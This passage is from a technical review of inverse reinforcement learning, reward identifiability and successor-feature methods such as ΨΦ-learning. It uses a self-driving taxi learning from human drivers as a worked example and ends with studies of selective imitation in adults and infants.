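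The scale doesn't matter if the taxi simply maximises the driver's reward. With either reward it would roll through every time, and so behave worse than the driver it learned from. The scale does matter if the taxi weighs the driver's gain against the alarm of a waiting cyclist. If it puts that alarm at 5 points, it would roll through with a gap of 13.86 but not with a gap of 1.386.

A steadiness of −1 with a gap of −1.386 also predicts 80%. This driver would rather stop but usually doesn't. Researchers rule this out by assuming that steadiness is positive. That is a sensible assumption about the driver's rationality, but it doesn't come from the record.

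### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this last difficulty into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases. A planner and reward function fit the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

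For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them fit. It only has to output the observed policy whatever reward it receives. The record therefore rules out no goal at all until the learner assumes something about how the driver plans. At the stop sign, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible planning with some human biases | Saves time, avoids collisions | An ordinary driver in a hurry |
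| Outputs the observed policy regardless of reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly rational, and wants to make exactly these movements |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes every movement and always picks the worst |
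| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible reward, negated | Wants delays and collisions but plans so badly as to avoid them |

Most people would choose the first row and say that it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that intuition with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument runs like this:

1. Any pair that fits can reproduce the policy, because a short instruction applies the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
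2. The pairs in the middle three rows consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, which puts them close to that minimum.
3. The sensible pair has to contain more than the policy does. It specifies, for every situation, how far the driver's conduct falls short of the driver's own goals, so it is probably longer.
4. The reversed pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

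The third step is a conjecture based on evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. The other steps are proven for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity can't be used to identify the right goal when the reversed pair is almost equally simple.

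Armstrong and Mindermann also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because at least one of the two is trivial in each of these pairs. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the learner chooses is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the recorded behaviour.

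In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reaches a similar view without the formalism. He supposes that the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because real learners have less to work with, but he still considers it wide open.

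Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, does not show which of the driver's actions are mistakes. A perfect model of the driver rolls through 80% of stop signs. To drive better, the taxi needs a model of human error to identify which conduct to discard, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair". Writing one is unlikely to be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

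Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. This seems fair for the commuter's left turn, where an occasional late start looks like random error. It is less convincing for the stop sign, because someone who rolls through four times in five isn't making random slips. Using a simple error model, we would infer that the driver wants to roll through.

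### Assumptions, other evidence and partial answers

One reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend, is to add assumptions and state them openly. People often agree about who is acting irrationally. The impossibility result applies to people too, so they must share some beliefs about goals and planning that they didn't get from observation alone. Earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss modelled specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This goes beyond the softmax model, which fails when someone repeats the same mistake.

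Other assumptions concern the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour rewards with a simple structure, either sparse or low-rank. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that softmax behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential for each state, and describes conventions that remove this ambiguity. For example, a learner could set the reward for stopping to zero in every situation. If it also knew the driver's steadiness and discount factor, it could then work out all other rewards from the driver's behaviour. But those rewards would be wrong if the driver finds stopping more annoying on a hill than on the flat.

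Evidence from outside the behaviour can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals produce the same call. Her decision procedure would reveal which goal she has, because she estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. This works only if the parts of the procedure mean what they seem to mean. A taxi might conceivably inspect another automated car's software in this way, but it can't do so with a human driver.

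People can also compare examples of behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued what can be inferred about reward from unlimited data of different kinds. If someone repeatedly judges which of two short stretches of driving is better, and makes softmax errors with a known temperature, their judgements determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Error-free judgements would reveal less, because the frequency of errors shows how large the difference in reward is between two stretches. However, a taxi learning from bystanders can't expect them to make these comparisons for it.

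Skalse and colleagues also ask whether the ambiguity matters for a given use. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function would produce and $g(R)$ what the learner wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Any two rewards that produce the same data must also give the same answer. This condition holds when $f(R)$ is a softmax driver's policy and $g(R)$ is the set of best policies in the same environment. A taxi with the same car, roads and destination as the commuter could therefore serve the commuter perfectly well without information about whether the commuter enjoys being in the middle of the junction.

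Rewards that explain the same behaviour can differ in a new environment where actions have different effects. This is because behaviour reveals only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Suppose pulling out into traffic has an average reward of −1. The reward could be −100 for a near miss, which happens once in a hundred times, and zero otherwise, or it could be −1 whatever happens. In fog, with ten near misses in a hundred, the first reward averages −10 and the second still averages −1. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the effects of actions change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can take any average value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the outcome, as a penalty for near misses does.

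### What more environments and more drivers add

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts. They regard the first as superficial because adding a constant to the reward, or changing its units, never changes the best behaviour in any environment. The second arises because two different goals may produce the same behaviour in one environment, and observing behaviour in more environments can reduce it.

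In one example, an agent in a grid always walks to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on a shortest route there. Adding walls that change the distances to x and y can distinguish these explanations. If the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then it values y too, and we can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

If the learner can design any environment it likes, the number of experiments it needs grows only as

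$$O\big(\log(d/\epsilon)\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ the error it will tolerate, on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. The learner first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. It then offers every other state against a gamble between best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 1,024 states and an error of about a thousandth, this takes roughly 30 experiments. The result assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state.

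A taxi can't redesign the junction, but the city might. Imagine that it installs a camera at the stop sign which catches every offence, and that the driver now rolls through 20% of the time instead of 80%. If $g$ is what rolling through is worth to the driver and $F$ is the cost of the fine, then

$$\beta g = 1.386, \qquad \beta(g - F) = -1.386$$

and so $F = 2g$. If the fine is 100 euros, rolling through is worth 50 euros to this driver. The fine provides a scale, so the learner can now separate steadiness from desire, as long as the driver's steadiness hasn't changed. It still can't rule out the reversed driver, who dislikes saving time, enjoys fines and tends to choose the worse option, because that driver would produce the same two percentages. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann's objection survives any number of environments.

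With steadiness known and positive, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits a softmax policy:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The learner can choose any value function $v$, and each choice gives exactly one reward that fits the observed behaviour, so the data leave one number per state undetermined. A driver who edges over the line may like edging forward or may want the better view from there, and behaviour in one environment doesn't separate the immediate reward from the future one. Cao and colleagues point out that many standard methods in effect take $v$ to be constant. Such a method treats the driver as short-sighted and would conclude that the driver likes edging forward.

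Two drivers with the same reward function can resolve this if they have different discount factors, or if their actions have sufficiently different effects. Cao and colleagues require that the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The tilde marks the second driver. In words, there must be no way of shifting reward between present and future that goes unnoticed in both drivers' behaviour. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant.

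This is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent calculation:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

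The unknowns are the two drivers' value functions, which contain $2|S|$ numbers, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank counts how many independent constraints the two policies place on them. One number has to stay free because adding a constant to the reward never shows in behaviour. If the drivers share an environment and differ only in patience, the condition becomes

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} P_{a_1} - P_{a_2} \\ \vdots \\ P_{a_1} - P_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = |S| - 1$$

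so the available actions must differ enough in their effects.

Rolland and colleagues also found a case in which no number of experts is enough. It arises whenever the state includes something that changes independently of the person's actions and of everything else in the state, such as the weather. A driver may hate rain or love it, but can't do anything about it, so the feeling never influences a choice. For the same reason, the gap often does no harm. A learner may not need the full reward, only one that leads to the best policy in a third environment, and the condition for that is weaker:

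$$\operatorname{rank}(M_{12}) = \operatorname{rank}(M_{123}) - |S|$$

$M_{12}$ is the large matrix above, and $M_{123}$ extends it with an expert in the third environment. The equation holds when watching that extra expert would add no information about the reward. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with 400 states and random wind. Observations of four experts under different winds weren't enough to identify the true reward, but the reward inferred from them produced the optimal policy under a wind that none of the four had faced.

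Knowing which features the reward depends on helps too. In a model of how a firm invests, also with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 the condition required. When Rolland and colleagues told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, it could recover the reward exactly.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers players who react to one another, as drivers do. The aim is only to learn a reward that preserves a player's best responses to the other, but even this can be impossible from one fixed pair of policies. A taxi might therefore learn more about other drivers if it varied its own approach to the junction. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers demonstrators who depart from the assumed model, as long as some nearby reward explains their conduct in every environment.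 The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from estimation error.

The theorems about several experts apply poorly to bystanders because they assume that all the experts have the same reward, and the commuter, the driver who rolls through and the ambulance crew have different ones. Differences in goals are more useful for inferring shared constraints, which is a separate problem. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in a changing environment can stand in for several experts. The taxi would then observe the same regular driver through roadworks, fog and the arrival of the camera, instead of pooling observations of a thousand strangers.

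### When the learner needs only the skill

A learner that only has to adopt the demonstrator's goal often doesn't need to know what that goal is. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. But the taxi has its own passenger and its own duty to stop, so performing as well as the driver by the driver's standards isn't what it needs.

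What it needs is knowledge of what happens after each action, and it can get much of this without settling anyone's motives. Cao and colleagues note that simple counting is enough:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{times } s' \text{ followed action } a \text{ in state } s}{\text{times a driver took action } a \text{ in state } s}$$

The estimate uses neither reward nor rationality, and it approaches the true probability if every action keeps occurring in every state. All five drivers in the table of planners and rewards leave the same record of how often a cyclist emerges from behind the parked van and how quickly oncoming cars slow down. The taxi can combine those frequencies with its own reward function and constraint to halt at the line.

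Counting outcomes gives no information about actions that nobody takes, and it misleads when the recorded state leaves out something that affected the outcome. It also misses some of what experienced drivers know. The commuter's waiting position in the middle of the junction may reflect years of near misses, and a taxi that relied on counts alone would have to see many of them before it chose the same spot. To use the commuter's choice itself as evidence, the taxi has to assume that it shares the goal behind it. That assumption is reasonable for avoiding collisions, which nearly every driver wants to do, but much weaker for stopping at an empty junction. Successor features, which predict totals of chosen features instead of a single reward, offer one way to reuse what drivers know for a different goal.

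## How can a learner reuse what others know for a goal of its own?

Successor features separate a driver's knowledge of what each action leads to from the driver's priorities. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed them in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for a single agent whose goals change over time. Filos and colleagues then used them to build PsiPhi-learning, also written ΨΦ-learning and pronounced "sci-fi".

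### Separating what happens from what it is worth

The method starts from a reward written as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the preferences $w$ give the weight of each feature. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ add up the same features over the future:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

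The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the discounted totals to expect after taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ from then on. The value of the action is $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$, where $w$ represents preferences. Anyone who knows a driver's totals can therefore calculate the value of that way of driving to someone else by using that person's preferences as $w$.

Suppose that both turns at the junction lead to the passenger's address by different routes. The only features are time saved and clearance kept from other road users, and the taxi has learned the totals of two drivers it often sees:

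| Turn now, and whose driving to follow afterwards | Time saved | Clearance kept | Score with preferences (0.2, 0.8) | Score with preferences (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then driver A | 8 | 1 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Right, then driver A | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Left, then driver B | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Right, then driver B | 1 | 7 | 5.8 | 1 |

B's right turn scores best, at 5.8, for a passenger who cares mostly about clearance, and A's left turn scores best, at 8, for one who cares only about time. If the two weights add up to 1, the best choice switches from B's turn to A's when the weight on time passes about 0.46, and the taxi can work this out without knowing why A is in a hurry.

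Barreto and colleagues call this way of choosing generalised policy improvement:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\, \max_k\, \psi^{k}(s,a)^\top w$$

Here $k$ runs over the drivers. The taxi repeats the calculation at every moment, so it can follow B through the junction and A along the empty road beyond it. Barreto and colleagues proved that, judged by the taxi's own preferences, the resulting policy does at least as well as the best driver, minus a penalty for errors in the estimated totals. Each score estimates how well the taxi would do if it stuck with one driver after this action. The taxi can later switch to any driver who scores better, which can only help. The theorem also covers bad drivers, such as a novice, whose totals score low and are ignored if the taxi has estimated them correctly.

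In one of their tests, an agent collected objects in four rooms, and the value of each type of object changed from task to task. Over 250 tasks, its average return was more than double that of another method that also reused old policies. However, that agent received rewards and learned its own policies, while the taxi has to estimate totals for people whose rewards it never sees.

### Learning the totals from behaviour

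ΨΦ-learning uses its labelled records to learn successor features $\psi^k$ and preferences $w^k$ for each agent $k$, and one set of features $\phi$ shared by all agents. It learns $\phi$ from the records, so nobody has to specify features such as "time saved" or "clearance" in advance.

The first part of the training is a behavioural cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \frac{\exp\big(\psi^k(s_t,a_t)^\top w^k\big)}{\sum_a \exp\big(\psi^k(s_t,a)^\top w^k\big)}$$

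The fraction is the softmax probability of the action that agent $k$ took, so the loss is small when this probability is high. With A's totals from the table and preferences of (0.2, 0), the probability that A turns left is 73%. With preferences of (1, 0), it is 99%. The direction of $w^k$ therefore represents what the agent wants, and its length how consistently the agent pursues it. A further penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

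Cloning alone can't support the comparison in the table. Adding 5 points to the scores of both A's turns would leave A's predicted choices unchanged, but it could lead the taxi to follow A instead of B. And if A cares only about time, A's choices don't reveal how much clearance A's driving keeps, which a careful passenger needs to know. An inverse temporal-difference loss supplies the missing information:

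$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \psi^k(s_t,a_t) - \phi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\tilde\psi^k(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \big\rVert$$

The tilde marks a copy that stays fixed while the rest is adjusted. The loss is lowest when the total from now on equals this moment's features plus the discounted total from the next moment on. Ordinary temporal-difference learning works out the totals from known features, while the inverse version also infers the features from totals that explain the behaviour. If A's total for time saved is 8 now and 7.8 a second later, and the discount factor is 0.9, the feature for this second should be 8 − 0.9 × 7.8 = 0.98. The same set of features has to fit every agent's totals.

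The third loss uses the learner's own experience:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \phi(s,a)^\top w^{\text{own}} - r^{\text{own}} \big\rVert$$

The taxi drives, receives rewards, and adjusts both the shared features and its own preferences until together they predict those rewards. This ensures that the features describe what matters to the taxi as well as to the drivers it watches. Two more losses train the taxi's own successor features by making them consistent with the rewards it receives and with the shared features.

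The taxi then includes its own policy in the comparison, so it can use what it has learned by trial and error if nobody else's driving is useful. Filos and colleagues also train two estimates of each set of successor features and use them pessimistically when selecting actions, because choosing the highest of many uncertain scores tends to favour overestimates.

Perfect training on the first two losses provably recovers each agent's reward only up to scale and potential shaping, so their motives remain ambiguous. This ambiguity does less harm here than in ordinary imitation, because the taxi replaces the other drivers' preferences with its own.

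### How strong the guarantee is

Filos and colleagues extended a bound by Barreto and colleagues to allow for errors in the learned features. If $w'$ stands for the taxi's preferences and $w_j$ for those of driver $j$, then:

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w'-w_j\rVert + 2\delta_r + \lVert w'\rVert\,\delta_\psi + \frac{\delta_r}{1-\gamma}\Big]$$

The left side is what the taxi loses by following this policy instead of the best possible one. The terms in the brackets are:

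- $\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w'-w_j\rVert$ is the distance between the taxi's preferences and those of the most similar driver, times the largest size the features can have at any moment. It is zero if some driver wants exactly what the taxi wants.
- $2\delta_r$ is the error from writing rewards as weighted sums of the learned features. It counts twice because the driver's reward and the taxi's reward can both be wrong.
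- $\lVert w'\rVert\,\delta_\psi$ is the error in the estimated successor features, scaled by the size of the taxi's preferences.
- $\delta_r/(1-\gamma)$ is the reward error again, this time added up over the future.

The factor in front is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 200 when it is 0.99. Suppose B's preferences are (0.3, 0.7) and the taxi's are (0.2, 0.8), a distance of about 0.14, and that $\phi_{\max}$ is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no errors, the bound allows a loss of 5.7 points, almost the score of the best turn in the table. A reward error of 0.01 would add 2.4 points.

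The bound also assumes that every demonstrator acts optimally for their own preferences, which few drivers do. In the highway experiments, Filos and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, which makes the bound infinite. The theory suggests that good features and at least one bystander with similar priorities should help, but only experiments can show how well the method works.

### Tests in traffic and in games

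The highway tests ran in a traffic simulator where the learner could see the states and actions of the five nearest cars. Scripted programs drove those cars. Filos and colleagues varied how the other drivers' goals related to the learner's:

| Other cars | Result |
|---|---|
| Same goal as the learner | Pure imitation learned fastest. ΨΦ-learning came close. |
| Standing still, while the learner had to accelerate and reach a certain lane | Imitation did badly. ΨΦ-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. |
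| Different target speeds, lanes and following distances | ΨΦ-learning clearly beat all the other methods. |

The third case is the most like real traffic. The second suggests that useless examples don't slow the learner down much. Results were similar in a game about collecting fruit, even though one of the three agents the learner watched acted at random.

The roundabout resembles the taxi's problem most closely. The other cars leave by the first or second exit, while the learner has to take the third, so none of them demonstrates its whole task. Filos and colleagues used this setting to test how well the method understands the other drivers. They inferred the drivers' rewards from recorded behaviour, trained a new agent on those rewards, and compared it with an agent trained on the true ones, which scores 1:

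| Method | Roundabout | Coin grid | Fruit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temporal-difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| SQIL (imitation combined with reinforcement learning) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The advantage is clear on the roundabout, small on the coin grid and absent in the fruit game. In a second roundabout test, cloning predicted a little over 80% of the other drivers' actions in new recordings, while the full method predicted about 95%, apparently because the learner's own practice improved the shared features. Filos and colleagues don't report how well the learner itself reached the third exit, which would be the most direct test of using others' skill for a different goal.

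The coin grid comes closer to such a test. The recorded agents collected either red or green coins, and the learner then faced new combinations of rewards and penalties, with a best possible score of 1.0. When both colours earned a reward, ΨΦ-learning and SQIL both scored 1.0 immediately. When one colour carried a penalty, ΨΦ-learning started at 0.2 and SQIL at 0. When both colours carried a penalty, ΨΦ-learning started at −0.4 and SQIL at −1.0.

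After one practice episode, ΨΦ-learning scored 1.0 on every task, while SQIL hadn't improved and needed up to 100 episodes. ΨΦ-learning adapts quickly because it only has to estimate a new set of preferences by simple regression. Similarly, a taxi with a new passenger would need new preference weights but wouldn't have to relearn how to drive.

These results come from three runs per condition in simple simulated worlds. The need for identity labels is also a problem in practice. A taxi at a junction sees most drivers once, for a few seconds, which is too short a time to estimate any driver's totals. Even if it could recognise every driver, the amount it had to learn would grow in proportion to the number of drivers.

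### Simpler ways to use the same records

Goal relabelling treats the place where a journey ended as if it had been the goal, so the learner does not need to model the other drivers. If a commuter meant to turn left but missed the gap and went right, the record still shows how to turn right. The learner labels it as a right turn and uses it to train a policy that takes the desired destination as an input. Zhang and Ohn-Bar's commands for passing cars work similarly.

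Relabelling requires neither the driver's identity nor a theory of their motives, but it only works for goals that the learner can identify from the outcome. The learner can identify "turn right" this way, but not "turn right, and accept a delay of up to ten seconds to give cyclists more room". Relabelling also doesn't distinguish luck from skill, so a driver who pulled out without looking and happened to avoid a crash becomes an example of how to reach the main road, as does the driver who rolled through the stop sign.

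A learner can also add other people's records to its own for offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from stored data without further practice. Each record consists of a state, an action, the state that followed and a reward. Other drivers' records lack the reward, but the taxi can calculate it with its own reward function. For example, if a car pulled out and forced another to brake, the taxi can score how bad that would be for its passenger.

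*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses this kind of scoring for a different purpose, helping agents cooperate. An agent that can't observe another's rewards learns a model of its own rewards, then applies it to the other agent's behavior to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place.

Once the records have rewards, the learner can combine the useful parts of different journeys, such as one driver's approach to the junction and another's exit from it. The main difficulty is that it can't try actions nobody in the data took, and it may greatly overestimate their value. A common remedy is to penalise the learner for departing from the recorded behaviour. Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, used such a penalty and found it important for performance. In traffic, though, the penalty could make the learner more likely to copy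 common violations, such as rolling through the stop sign.

Changing priorities is easier with successor features than with goal relabelling or an ordinary offline method. Goal relabelling handles a new destination but not a new balance between speed and clearance. An ordinary offline method handles any reward the designer can write down, but it usually has to retrain when the reward changes.

### What newer methods add

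Several later methods drop assumptions that ΨΦ-learning makes about the data. Zheng and colleagues' method does not require each record to be labeled with who produced it. Their model assumes that two consecutive steps serve the same hidden "intention", infers that intention from the pair, and predicts which states will follow. Given some data with rewards for a new task, it then selects among intentions much as ΨΦ-learning selects among drivers.

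On 40 simulated tasks, the method improved returns by a median of 1.8 times over the alternatives and raised success rates by 36%. When a robot arm moved a block in one example, the model inferred different intentions for picking it up and putting it down. An inferred intention can therefore be a stage of a task rather than a person's overall goal. This may help the taxi, because a few seconds of a stranger's driving could be enough to learn how to handle one stage of a junction.

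In *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), the learner practises many tasks with known rewards before it watches a demonstrator. It learns the features those tasks share, so it mainly has to infer the demonstrator's preferences, which took fewer than 100 recorded journeys. In grid, highway and roundabout tests, it recovered rewards up to ten times more accurately than methods that had prepared by inferring other demonstrators' rewards. A taxi could do this practice in a simulator before it watched anyone.

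ΨΦ-learning also requires the actions of the drivers it observes, which a camera doesn't record. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* that a learner doesn't need these actions. It adjusts its policy until its feature totals match an expert's, and can do this from a single demonstration that shows only the states. But matching all the expert's totals means adopting the expert's goal too, so the method solves the problem of viewpoint but not that of different goals.

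*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines a few demonstrations of the target task with many of related tasks. A classifier is trained to judge whether an action fits the task shown in a given demonstration, using behaviour from other tasks as counterexamples. A second component estimates how many steps separate the learner from states an expert would visit, and rewards the learner for getting closer. The robots and simulated agents succeeded in 81.2% of trials on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best rival on each task. The method still needs a few demonstrators who share the learner's goal.

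Drivers also react to one another, and Filos and colleagues left this strategic behaviour to future work. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends generalised policy improvement to games in which two players take turns. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers players who act at the same time. Its successor features average over what each agent expects the others to do, which helps distinguish a driver who waits out of caution from one who expects the other car to go first.

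Zhang and colleagues tested this in a game where two players could each collect private gems worth 1 point or go together for one worth 6. The learned policies earned 2.95 points on average, compared with 3.58 for the experts and 2.59 for the better of two rival methods. They also applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to reach the same place to get a reward, and inferred that the leaders mostly valued certain locations, while the followers valued being close to their partner. They warn that recorded behaviour gives little evidence about the rewards of states that nobody visited. A taxi that has never seen a car block the junction should therefore not trust its estimate of how bad blocking it would be.

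Most of this work assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lets tasks differ only in their rewards. That assumption fails for the ambulance, because other cars make room for it but wouldn't for a taxi. Nikulski (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, derived a bound showing how performance declines as the effects of actions diverge, and tested the approach in a grid world. The taxi could use such a bound to discount the ambulance's totals if it had an estimate of how much the effects of their actions differ.

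### When speeding pays

None of these changes stops the learner from copying a violation that serves its preferences. Suppose the taxi also watches driver C, who speeds through the right turn and beyond. C's totals are 10 for time saved and 5 for clearance, partly because the road happened to be empty. With the careful passenger's preferences of (0.2, 0.8), C's turn scores 6.0 and B's lawful turn scores 5.8, so the taxi will speed even for this passenger.

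The learner is working as designed here. Generalised policy improvement guarantees that it does at least as well as every driver in the comparison, judged by its own preferences. If those preferences don't penalise speeding, this includes doing at least as well as the driver who saves time by speeding.

One remedy is to add the seconds spent above the limit as a third feature, with a negative weight. If C speeds for 5 seconds in total, a penalty of 0.1 per second lowers C's score to 5.5, and the careful taxi follows B again. But for the passenger who cares only about time, C's score falls from 10 to 9.5, still above A's 8. The penalty would have to exceed 0.4 per second to change that choice, ten times the 0.04 that is enough for the careful passenger.

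A constraint is meant to hold for both passengers. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates the goal of a task from limits on how the learner may pursue it. Its version of generalised policy improvement estimates how large a penalty for violations each new task needs for the learner to respect the limits, so the penalty would be larger with a hurried passenger than with a careful one. In simulations, the learner entered unsafe states less often than with other methods, but the designer has to specify the constraint.

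If some drivers stop at the sign even when the road is empty, ΨΦ-learning might discover a "stopped at the sign" feature by itself, because it would help explain their behaviour. But the taxi sets its weights by fitting them to its own reward. If that reward doesn't include stopping, the fitted weight will be about zero, however many drivers stop. To learn the rule from other drivers, the taxi would have to treat what they have in common differently from what each of them wants.

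## Whom should a learner copy?

The taxi could choose carefully whom to copy, instead of separating a driver's skill from the rest of the driver's behaviour. Generalised policy improvement makes this kind of choice, but only after the taxi has estimated what each driver's behaviour leads to. People often choose whom to copy based on much less evidence.

### Copying someone who wants the same things

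In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) tested whether adults prefer to copy someone who shares their goals. They recruited 150 people in Britain for an online game in which the player crosses a grid to collect one coloured gem per level. Players lost one point for each step and earned points for the gem according to its colour, under one of two point schemes. Participants also watched simulated agents that always took the best route under one of these schemes. Agents with the participant's scheme were "aligned" and the others were "misaligned".

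In the opening levels, participants saw which gems two of the agents preferred. Later levels withheld information, so that copying an agent became useful:

| What participants didn't know | How many followed the aligned agent |
|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 63 of 72 in both levels (87.5%) |
| What a new set of gems was worth | 50 of 72 (69.4%), then 55 of 72 (76.4%) |
| What new gems were worth, with only unfamiliar agents to copy | 52 of 78 (66.7%), then 41 of 78 (52.6%) |

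Guessing would give 50%. For the last row, the paper also reports accuracies of 65.8% and 53.2% for a regression that predicted each choice from the participant's point scheme.

The people in that row had earlier watched two newcomers choose gems alongside the original agents. One newcomer made the same choices as the aligned agent, so a participant could guess that this newcomer would share the participant's taste in other gems. The taxi would be relying on a similar inference if it followed a stranger's example at an unfamiliar junction after seeing that stranger handle a roundabout just as a familiar, like-minded driver does.

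Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that curiosity explains the chance result in the final level, because some people may have wanted to find out what the gem they had passed over was worth. That is possible, but they didn't measure curiosity, and the share who followed the aligned agent went up in the other group's final level, which also had gems of unknown value. The evidence that people extend their trust to strangers therefore comes from a single level. Only 16 of the 78 participants wrote that they had used this strategy, though they averaged 155 points, compared with 135 for the rest. Across the whole experiment, 53 people mentioned choosing at random.

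Participants may also have thought the misaligned agent was bad at the game, although the instructions said all agents were equally capable. In the taxi example, a competent driver with another destination can be a good model for most of the journey, but an incompetent one is a poor model even when going to the same address.

### What infants and children copy

A learner that has chosen a model still has to decide which of the model's actions to copy. A 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király suggested that 14-month-old infants do this sensibly. As *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes it, an adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself.

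On the "rational" reading, infants assume that an adult with free hands must have a good reason to use her head instead of her hands, while an adult with full hands has no choice. The taxi could apply the same reasoning to a driver who crosses the centre line to get round a fallen tree. It should cross the line only if something blocks its own lane too.

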